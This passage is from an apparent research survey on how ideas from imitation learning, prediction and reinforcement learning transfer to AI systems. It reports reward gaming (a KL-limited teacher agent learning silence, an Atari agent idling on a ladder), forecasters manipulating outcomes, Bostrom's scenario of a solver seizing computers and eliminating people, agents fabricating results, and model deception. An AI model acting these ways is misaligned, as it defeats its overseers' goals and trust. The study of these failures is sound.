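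Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this lesson is overstated. The classic argument multiplies the average error rate per step by T, the number of steps, to get the chance of ever leaving the expert's path. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. If the expert is deterministic, imitator and expert pass through the same states until they first differ, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the imitator's. The expected loss is at most this chance times R, the largest possible total reward.

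The remaining step is to show that training makes the chance small. Foster and colleagues use the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Summed over a run, this scores the probability of the whole run, whereas counting errors scores an average step. Suppose the expert's policy is one of N candidates that the model can represent. With n recorded runs, the loss in reward is then, with probability 1 − δ, at most

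8R × ln(2N/δ) / n.

For a fixed R, this bound does not depend on the number of steps, T. With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the imitator loses at most 1.4% of R, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T. Without further assumptions about the candidates, no interactive method can improve on this bound in general.

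The choice of loss matters mainly because real training is inexact. Foster and colleagues prove that counting errors works equally well if all the candidates are deterministic and the chosen one matches every recorded action. But if the match is slightly imperfect, the factor T can return, while the guarantee for the logarithmic loss weakens only by a corresponding amount.

The result has limits. N stays fixed as tasks get longer only if the same parameters govern every step, as they do in a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. If each step has separate parameters, ln N grows with the task length T, and the quadratic growth returns. If the expert acts randomly, the number of recordings needed can grow quadratically even with the logarithmic loss and interactive access. If no candidate matches the expert, the answer depends on how the mismatch is measured.

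Foster and colleagues varied the length from 50 to 500 steps in experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, and the loss hardly changed. In a third task, where a small language model had to close open brackets in the right order, the loss did grow with length. They attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex for longer strings, and an indirect measure of that complexity also grew with length. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, but it is a worst case for one analysis of one algorithm, and it was wrongly treated as a fact about all learning from recordings.

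### Must a language model's errors compound exponentially?

A more drastic claim about growing errors concerns language models. If each token (a word or part of a word) is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, all n tokens are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 1%, this is 37% for 100 tokens, and it approaches zero as the output gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the argument to work by Nouha Dziri and colleagues on multi-step problems and to a 2023 post by Yann LeCun, the title of which described such models as "exponentially diverging and doomed". *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) discusses it as the "snowballing errors" criticism.

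The formula is correct for a chain of independent steps in which a single mistake is final. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state these assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and reach the optimistic conclusion that a gain that looks negligible on a test of single steps can make much longer tasks possible. The longest task that a model with error rate e per step completes half the time has ln(½)/ln(1 − e) steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%.

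Sinha and colleagues then tested the independence assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but without intermediate reasoning, even the best made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and making the models larger did not fix this. So errors made further errors more likely, which is worse than the independence the formula assumes. Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. One of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single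 turn.

Real agents show the same dependence, but they also recover in ways the formula rules out. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of AI agents on software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. A wrong step made the next step about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. But after a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. Software agents often failed to notice their errors but recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed what they had missed. Computer-use agents more often noticed a mistake but stayed stuck.

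Dependence between errors can raise or lower the chance of a flawless run. Suppose each run has 100 steps, 2% of runs get half their steps wrong, and the other 98% are perfect. The average error rate is still 1% per step, yet 98% of runs contain no error, compared with 37% if errors were independent. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) finds evidence that runs do tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong. It treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which runs will fail this way.

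Recovery changes an agent's long-run behaviour. An agent that slips into a bad state with probability 1% per step, and gets back with probability 20% per step, will be in a good state about 95% of the time, however long the task. If one slip in a hundred is beyond repair, the success rate again decays exponentially, but slowly, with half of the runs failing within about 7,000 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses a model of this type, in which long-run survival depends mainly on how fast the agent detects and repairs its errors. Irreparable slips deserve attention because Rahman and colleagues found that even some runs scored as solved had deleted data or fabricated results on the way.

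Theorists have also proposed replacements for the exponential formula. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that reliability depends on those tokens. If their number grows slowly with length, so does the chance of failure. They call this a synthesis rather than a derivation, and nobody has yet measured all of its quantities on a single benchmark. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proves that the accumulated error has an upper bound when the parts of an output depend mostly on their neighbours, and a lower bound when dependencies run through the whole text. Majumdar considers code typical of the first case. An idealized verifier that occasionally corrects the output reduces the error.

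Together, this evidence shows that errors don't have to compound exponentially. Any particular agent may still be unreliable over long tasks, because how much errors affect a long task depends on how they cluster and how often the agent can undo them.

### Asking a predictor for a high score

A model trained to imitate mediocre players will play as they do. In 2021 Lili Chen and colleagues introduced the decision transformer, which was designed to get better play from recordings of such players. It learns to predict each action from the situation and the return, which is the total reward the player went on to collect. To use it, one enters the current situation and a high return, then carries out the action it predicts for a player who is about to score highly.

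Repeating the actions that once led to a high score makes sense in a deterministic world, because they will lead to that score again. Hiroki Furuta and colleagues justified the approach by treating each recorded run as an optimal example of how to reach the outcome it reached. Paster, McIlraith and Ba object in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that in a world with chance events, a run may have reached its outcome by luck.

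Their example has three actions, which the recorded player chose equally often. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the other gamble never pays exactly 1. Among the recorded runs that paid 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the first gamble and won. A policy that asks for a return of 1 copies these proportions and earns on average

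⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17,

although the safe action would have given it exactly what it asked for. Unlimited data would not change the result. The runs that paid 1 form a sample in which the gamble always succeeds, and a policy trained on them acts as if that were how the gamble works.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind can reliably reach a requested outcome only if knowing that a run reached it gives no information about how chance events turned out in that run. Their fix, ESPER, groups runs so that a run's group gives no information about its luck, then labels each run with its group's average return. The policy then takes a high average as its target. In a gambling game, the groups can correspond to the player's possible actions, so runs where a gamble won are grouped with runs where the same gamble lost.

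They compared ESPER with a decision transformer and with CQL, which estimates the value of actions. The three tests were the gambling example, Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, and a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048. The highest possible average score in each was 1.

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
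| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The decision transformer's Connect Four score is doubtful, because Paster and colleagues put it at no more than 0.2 elsewhere in the same paper. ESPER scores higher on either figure, but how the decision transformer compares with CQL depends on which figure is right. In the game 2048, training the decision transformer on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve its performance.

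Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that even a little randomness can make a return-conditioned policy choose badly. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and another gives 1 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. Only the second ever gives 1, so a policy conditioned on a reward of 1 always takes it and gets 0.01 on average. Conditioning on 0.99 would fix this, but in another of their examples no target reward works. There, the good action gives 1 with probability 99% and the bad one with probability 1%, and the recorded player chose the good action only 1% of the time. The two actions then produce equally many successes in the data, so a policy conditioned on 1 picks each action half the time and gets 0.5 on average.

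Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a positive result. Let ε be the largest chance that a step departs from what a deterministic rule would predict, and α the share of recorded runs that achieve the requested return. With a suitable request, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most

ε × (1/α + 3) × T².

In a fully deterministic world, ε is zero and the shortfall disappears, provided that some recorded runs achieve the optimal return and the user knows to ask for it. Such runs can be hard to get. In one deterministic example with T steps, the number of recordings needed grows as 10^(T/2), or about ten billion for 20 steps, because a high return requires a long series of good choices that the recorded player rarely made. Methods that estimate the value of each state can instead combine the good beginning of one run with the good end of another.

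In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' benchmark tests, value-based methods were far better than return-conditioned methods at steering a simulated ant through mazes, where success required combining parts of different runs. The return-conditioned methods did well on a pen-handling task, where the human demonstrations were already of high quality. None of these tasks had random dynamics, so luck does not explain the failures in the mazes. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a related limit, with performance following the requested return up to about the best return in the data and dropping sharply beyond that.

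### Staying close to a prediction of someone trustworthy

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text, by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure of quality. Since no such measure captures exactly what people want, they also penalize the new policy for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

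KL(π‖β) = Σ π(x) × ln(π(x)/β(x)),

where π is the new policy, β is the original or base model, and the sum runs over possible outputs x. It measures, in units called nats, how much evidence an observer would get on average that the outputs came from π and not from β. It is large if π often does things that β almost never does.

The KL penalty seems to keep the system within the range of human behaviour, since the base model predicts people and the new policy stays close to the base model. A developer can use the penalty without accepting that inference, because the penalty also helps keep training stable. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the inference fails because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far apart.

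In the proof, the trusted person never performs some act, while the base model β and the new policy π each perform it with probability ε/2, for any ε up to 1. Then KL(π‖β) is zero and KL(trusted‖β) is below ε, but KL(π‖trusted) is infinite because the new policy sometimes does what the trusted person never does. With ε = 0.01, the base model performs the act with probability 0.5%, so a policy that performed it every time would be only 5.3 nats from the base model. Training a predictor makes KL(trusted‖β) small, so the predictor rarely rules out what the person does. Safety requires a small KL(π‖trusted), which the penalty on KL(π‖β) doesn't ensure.

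More data need not close this kind of gap. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal base model that does Solomonoff induction on the record of trusted actions. Once any event with a short description happens for the first time, some policy can get nearly the highest achievable reward while staying within a small KL budget of the base model. The budget depends on the length of the program needed to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to be reached, but not on how safely the trusted people behaved.

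The proof resembles the construction of the dogmatic prior for AIXI. For every hypothesis about how the people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until the event and predicts reward-maximizing behavior afterward. The extra instructions take a few more bits, say 30, so the altered hypothesis starts with at least 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the original. No observation before the event can reduce that ratio, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then. A policy that follows the altered hypotheses after the event therefore incurs a total penalty of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, over its lifetime. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

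To test whether real systems behave similarly, they trained an agent to play the teacher in a conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base model. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of each student reply, which another program scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The agent's architecture limited it to a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

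With a budget of 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of the budget at the start, because once the transcript contained a few silent turns, the base model predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher used silence only part of the time. The 20-nat teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of cases and above the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not weaken the effect, and at 20 nats a larger share of their turns were empty. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

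A budget of 10 nats can allow a behaviour that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agent is further from people than from the model of people, though they did not measure this distance. They also acknowledge that the experiment does not test the whole theorem. The theorem relies on reward-maximizing behaviour being simple in general, whereas silence happens to be simple, and Mixtral only roughly approximates an ideal Bayesian predictor.

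Their proposed fix is to replace the base model with a pessimistic imitator. This imitator keeps every hypothesis about the trusted person that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then within the same KL divergence of the person. This proof of transfer requires the true description to be kept, which happens with high probability if the plausibility threshold is suitable.

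Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of such an imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to rely on it where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. The system would also need people available to answer its requests, and a policy kept this close to human behaviour might never find some of the best actions a more capable planner could take.

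## Do predictors and problem-solvers behave like goal-seeking agents?

A predictor can fail when someone gives it an agent's job. People also expect systems that only predict or calculate to behave like agents with goals. An agent with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, but it doesn't follow that a route planner or a weather model will do the same.

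### Two senses of "optimizer"

This inference looks safer than it is because the word "optimizer" has two meanings, which *Two senses of “optimizer”* (Skalse, 2019) distinguishes. A program can be an optimizer because it solves a stated optimization problem, as a linear programming solver does when it finds the most profitable load for a van with a given volume and weight limit. A system can also be an optimizer because it reliably pushes its surroundings toward some state, as a person does when tidying a room.

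Running an optimization algorithm and steering the environment are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. If someone wired the solver's output to a robot's motors, we would have no reason to expect the robot to end up anywhere in particular. Skalse gives the opposite example of a simple reinforcement learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to. It learns to steer its environment without running an optimization algorithm internally.

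*Selection vs Control* (Demski 2019) draws a similar distinction, based on how a process can evaluate its options. In selection, the process can try an option, see how good it is and try another, and only the final output matters. In control, the process gets only one path. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best one, and each turn it makes changes which turns it can make later. A chess program does both, since it searches through many possible moves but plays only one of them. Its search can only be as good as its model of the game, while its success as a controller depends on what happens in the actual game.

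Demski doesn't have an exact definition and finds problems with each candidate. One candidate defines control as the case where choices affect later choices. That would exclude bandit problems, but Demski still counts the gambler as a controller because every pull wins or loses real money.

The distinction also matters in the other direction, because a safety check that looked only for internal search could miss a powerful controller. Demski was responding to a paper on learned optimizers, co-written by Skalse, that counted a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally. That definition excludes plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments with no apparent search.

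### Can a solver turn into an agent?

Skalse's main example of an argument that switches between the two senses comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom discusses "tool AI", software meant to work on the tasks people give it without acting as an agent. He imagines a program with search methods so sophisticated that it plans its own search, including which areas to explore and how to use its computing resources. It might then produce a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it.

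This argument starts with a program that gets better at organizing a calculation and ends with one that acts on the world. Skalse says Bostrom never explains the step between them. A computer could become extremely fast at solving linear programs and still output only a list of numbers. Another computer that solves linear programs might also try to stop people from turning it off, and it could well be the slower of the two.

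One commenter on Skalse's post replied that only an abstract algorithm is confined to its problem. A real solver is a physical machine with side effects, and it can affect more of its surroundings if the barriers around it fail. The commenter concluded that every solver already optimizes its environment to some extent, and that Bostrom understood this and wasn't confusing two ideas. Others answered that affecting the environment isn't the same as steering it. For example, a computer warms its room but doesn't bring it to any particular temperature.

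Another commenter gave a more specific mechanism. Suppose a solver looks for the program that will deliver its answer soonest, and then runs it. One candidate might break into a bank account over the internet, order better hardware and finish earlier than any program that just calculates. The solver could pick it with no aim beyond speed. But this works only if the solver can predict effects outside the computer and counts them when it compares programs. If it estimates speed by a fixed formula, such as the number of operations, new hardware doesn't improve the estimate and the incentive disappears.

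With those assumptions added, Bostrom's scenario is possible, which is all the passage claims. It doesn't show that a solver becomes an agent merely by becoming powerful.

People could also widen a solver's scope by describing how the world works in a problem, asking the solver which actions would achieve a goal, and carrying them out. One commenter noted that a solver left alone won't generally rewrite itself into an agent, but a training procedure can change it from outside, so a system that is only a solver early in training can become an agent later.

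### When a forecast changes the outcome

Predictors can affect the world through the people who read their forecasts. The incentives this creates depend on how forecasters are scored. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the reported probability and what then happens. It is strictly proper if the forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting their true belief.

Squared error is a standard example. If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected loss is

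q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures the forecaster's inaccuracy, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. If the forecaster can't influence q, the second term is fixed, and only reporting p = q minimizes the loss.

The theory's founders knew they needed to assume that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote John McCarthy stating this assumption outright in 1956. The transfer error would be to rely on a proper scoring rule to keep a forecaster honest when its forecasts change what happens.

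Suppose a newspaper forecasts the probability that shops will run out of flour, and readers stock up when the forecast is high. If the newspaper reports p, the actual probability of a shortage becomes 0.2 + 0.4p. The only accurate report is ⅓, because 0.2 + 0.4 × ⅓ = ⅓.

| Report | Resulting probability | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
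| ⅓ | 0.333 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| ½ | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |

The loss for a report p is 0.2 + 0.2p², so a report of 0 scores best. That report is false, since a shortage still happens one time in five, but it makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists the general problem, that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer, among those Bostrom saw in question-answering AI.

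In the flour example, the false forecast at least makes a shortage less likely. The incentive can also push toward disaster, as in a bank-run example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Here, too, depositors react to the forecast, and the probability of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the forecaster reported a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, the actual probability would become the one it reported. Under squared error, reporting 10% or 90% gives a loss of 0.09. Reporting 100% gives the lowest loss, 0.054, and makes the probability of a run 94.6%. The forecaster has no preference about banks, but if it minimizes its loss and takes its own influence into account, it will announce that a run is certain and very probably cause one.

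Such failures are normal. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one report is accurate but another scores better. If the link between forecasts and outcomes is smooth and chosen at random, a report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both accurate and best. For yes-or-no events and squared error, they also prove that the best-scoring report's error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the report's distance from ½. In the flour example, this limit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is exactly the error of reporting 0.

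### Getting honest forecasts back

A better scoring rule can only partly fix this. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, some scoring rule will keep the best report as close to accurate as desired. But every rule that achieves high accuracy this way penalizes errors at some probabilities far more than errors at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near ⅔ and a few cents for accuracy near ½. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

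Another approach keeps the scoring rule and changes how the forecaster learns. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied "performative prediction", machine learning in which a model's predictions alter the data. They distinguish a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss when its effect on the data is counted, from a performatively stable one, which has the lowest loss on the data it produces when those data are treated as fixed. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the accurate ones.

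Repeated retraining can find a stable forecast. Suppose the newspaper first reports 0 and observes shortages 20% of the time. It then reports 20% and observes 28%, reports 28% and observes 31.2%, and so on. Each round removes 60% of the remaining distance to ⅓. The loss function is the same one that made 0 the best report, but retraining never rewards a forecast for making the event more predictable. Knowing only that a system "minimizes prediction error" is therefore not enough to tell whether it will manipulate outcomes.

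An accurate forecast can still be harmful. In the bank example, retraining leads to a forecast of 10% if the initial forecast is below 60%, and to 90% if it is above 60%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the bank's prospects depend on the initial one.

Sometimes no accurate forecast is possible. In a Covid example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a wave exceeds ½, and distancing always prevents the wave, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by making two conditional forecasts, one with distancing and one without. What happens in each case doesn't depend on the forecast, so both forecasts can be accurate.

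Even so, the usual scoring rules may not reward honest forecasts. Suppose a doctor will use whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast success rate. One works 60% of the time and the other 10%. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor picks the first, and the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster claims that the first never works, the doctor picks the second, so the false claim is never tested and the expected error falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

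Boeken and colleagues offer two repairs. In a decision like the doctor's, the forecaster can be paid mainly for how well the decision turns out, and a smaller amount for accuracy. Alternatively, the score can be an unbiased estimate of the mismatch between the forecast, p, and the probability it produces, q. For squared error, this means scoring (p − q)² and dropping the uncertainty term. Given two independent outcomes under the same forecast, y₁ and y₂, each 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages to (p − q)². This estimate needs an event that can happen more than once, which makes it hard to apply to a single bank.

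### Is a language model a simulator?

Language models are first trained to predict existing text, in a stage called pretraining. After OpenAI's GPT models became popular, several people suggested that such a model might choose to write text that makes its later predictions easier. *Simulators* (janus, Conjecture, 2022), the best-known argument against treating these models as agents, describes this suggestion and rejects it.

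Pretraining gives a model no reason to write predictable text, try to improve itself or resist shutdown, though an agent that valued correct predictions might do these things. During pretraining, the model's output never becomes its next input, and the next word of the text stays the same whatever probabilities the model assigns, so q in the flour example is fixed. The standard pretraining loss is the logarithmic one, which is strictly proper, so the original guarantee of honesty applies. This holds less clearly once later models learn from texts that include earlier models' published output, though training on whatever texts exist is then closer to the newspaper's repeated retraining than to planned manipulation.

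Janus proposes calling the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, and compares them to the laws of physics and the things those laws govern. A physical law applies equally to a burglar and to the lock on the door. Likewise, a model can write a villain's schemes convincingly and then write the scene in which they fail. The characters may have goals and make plans, so a simulator can still produce dangerous behaviour, but Janus argues that these goals belong to the character and can change with the prompt.

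The argument assumes that the model has learned the prediction task rather than some other goal that happened to fit the training data. The claim that pretraining is myopic also needs qualifying. Training adjusts the computation at one word partly to improve predictions of later words, so a model can learn to prepare for those predictions in advance. Janus acknowledges this, and such preparation is different from choosing words for their effects on the world.

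Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that these models are predictors, not imitators. For example, some web pages show a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a message but practically impossible to reverse, followed by the message. The person who made the page started with the message, but a model reading from left to right would have to reverse the hash to predict it, which is far harder than anything the person did. "Simulator" may therefore be a poor description of how the model makes its predictions and of how capable it could become. A system that could reverse hashes would be an extraordinary solver in Skalse's first sense, but the objection gives no reason to think that pretraining creates goals.

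### What reinforcement learning changes

Today's assistants have been through much more than pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers give the model conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it to make preferred answers more likely. This stage, called post-training, grew substantially in 2025. It now includes what RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026) calls character training, which builds traits, values and a manner of speaking into the model's weights. Developers also let these models act. The software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied edit files, run programs and work with the results.

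Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, extended the simulator view to models trained with human feedback, describing them as simulators fixed into playing one helpful character. That may be true, but janus's argument about pretraining can't establish it, because in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own scored output. Its words therefore affect what it learns from, which janus ruled out for pretraining. Whether a model trained this way pursues reward is a separate question. Extending the simulator view to these models requires a proof that it still holds, or at least evidence from trained models.

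Marks and colleagues at Anthropic collect such evidence. Their persona selection model holds that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In support, they report that models largely reuse the internal representations they learned in pretraining, including those of character traits. A post-trained model also tends to continue text much as a pretrained one does when the text is outside the usual chat format. For example, when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the request as part of a programming file and completed the file.

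They also found evidence that a post-trained model is no longer purely a predictor. In one test, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide whether the model calculates the odds of a dice roll (heads) or writes a program to poison a city's water supply (tails). The message breaks off just before the result, and the model must continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with the sides swapped, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model it was built from typically gave both sides about even odds, as a predictor of fair coins should.

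This result does not show that the model has goals separate from the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues describe several explanations and don't think the current evidence settles the matter. The underlying model may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own, or it may have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. The Assistant's traits may also carry over into everything the model writes, in which case any agency would still belong to the Assistant character.

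They also describe a case in which understanding the characters would not be enough. Suppose a pretrained model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know the answer, but the system as a whole still deceives the user.

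How far the simulator view applies may therefore depend on how much post-training a model has had. Marks and colleagues have not noticed the Assistant's character becoming a worse guide to behaviour as post-training expanded in 2025, though they have not measured this. They expect that much heavier post-training would give models more opportunity to develop agency that doesn't come from any character. Reinforcement learning can produce capable agents without characters to draw on, since programs that started from random settings and learned from no human games have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go.

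## Do results about single choices hold for sequences of choices?

Taking the action with the highest immediate reward is the best rule in a bandit but not always in an MDP, as the quick and slow example showed. Other results about single choices can fail in similar ways for sequences of choices.

The difference between reward and value is one source of trouble. If a designer asks people whether a move in a bandit was good, it doesn't matter whether they judge its immediate payoff (reward) or its long-run consequences (value). In an MDP the two can lead to different answers, and people may judge value when the designer meant to ask about reward.

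### Paying for progress

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* how far this can mislead a planner. Their example has three states, which we can call the waiting room, the stepping stone and the prize. Each attempt to leave the waiting room has a small probability ε of moving the agent to the stepping stone. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step at the stepping stone, where it can stay or move on to the prize. The prize gives a reward of M and sends the agent back to the waiting room.

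The best policy is to keep moving, which earns on average

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.97. The worst policy is to stay on the stepping stone, which earns −1.

Suppose the designer rewards progress by giving the stepping stone a reward of 5 instead of −1. An agent that stays there collects 5 per step, while one that keeps moving averages 1.03 because it spends nearly all its time in the waiting room. An agent that maximizes the designer's reward therefore stays, which is the worst policy under the true reward. The same happens with any stepping-stone reward above 0.99, about 1% of the prize.

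Marklund and colleagues call the mistake conflation and measure its degree, β, by how far the designer's reward moves from the true reward r towards the value V:

(1 − β)r + βV.

Since the task never ends, they measure a state's value by adding up the expected reward at each step from there on, minus the long-run average reward per step. The waiting room's value is 97.1 below the stepping stone's and 99.0 below the prize's. The stepping stone has a low reward but a high value, so a β of just over 2% is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above zero, the trap appears once M is large enough and ε small enough.

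Only an agent that adds up rewards over time falls into the trap. An agent that received the values as rewards but just moved to the next state with the highest reward would leave the stepping stone, because 99.0 is more than 97.1.

The example is fragile because the agent can't visit the high-reward state often and can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value but low reward. Marklund and colleagues find both features in an Atari experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who learned rewards from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the rewards.

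The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. They leave a more general theorem to future work.

### How a learned reward comes to contain value

The usual way to learn a reward function from people is to show them two short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer, a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017. The method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, both contain zero reward, and the method assumes that people are indifferent. But people would probably choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

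Marklund and colleagues consider people who judge clips by their rewards plus the value of the final state. They prove that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the method learns the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, an agent that plans with this function stays on the stepping stone. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

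Van Roy proposes to fix this by giving the model of human choice two parts, the rewards in the clip and the value of the state where it ends, and learning both from the same comparisons. Marklund and colleagues caution that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example even a slightly incomplete separation is enough to cause the trap.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, reach a milder conclusion because they assume that people judge something else. In their account, people prefer the clip with fewer mistakes. The size of a mistake is given by the optimal advantage,

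A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. Earlier work by Knox and others found that this account predicts human preferences better than total reward does.

If a planner receives the exact advantages as rewards, it still behaves optimally, whatever the discount factor. No action has a reward above 0, so no plan can total more than 0, and always taking the best action achieves that total. In the three-state example, staying on the stepping stone has an advantage of −1.97, so waiting there lowers the agent's total reward. Using the advantage as a reward penalizes the agent for failing to make use of a good position, whereas using the value rewards it just for being in one.

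The learned advantages are only estimates, however, and a constant error can't be detected from the data, because adding the same number to every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips scores higher. Suppose a robot has to leave a corridor and each step has a reward of −1. A step towards the exit has an advantage of 0. A step back has an advantage of −2, since the robot wastes that step and another to undo it. If the learned advantages are all 1.5 too high, a step back followed by a step forward gives a total of −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, and a planner that maximizes the total will make the robot pace back and forth forever. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step would still leave, because the constant doesn't change how the actions rank.

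Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds. In 75 of 1,080 training runs, the planner and the agent that took the highest-scoring action performed differently. The researchers correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those runs, based on whether the highest total for any loop was positive or negative. Adding clips that continue with zero reward after the task has ended reduces the error, because the clips fix the level that the comparisons don't determine. It doesn't eliminate the error, though, and they warn that learned rewards often give planners an arbitrary bias towards or against ending a task.

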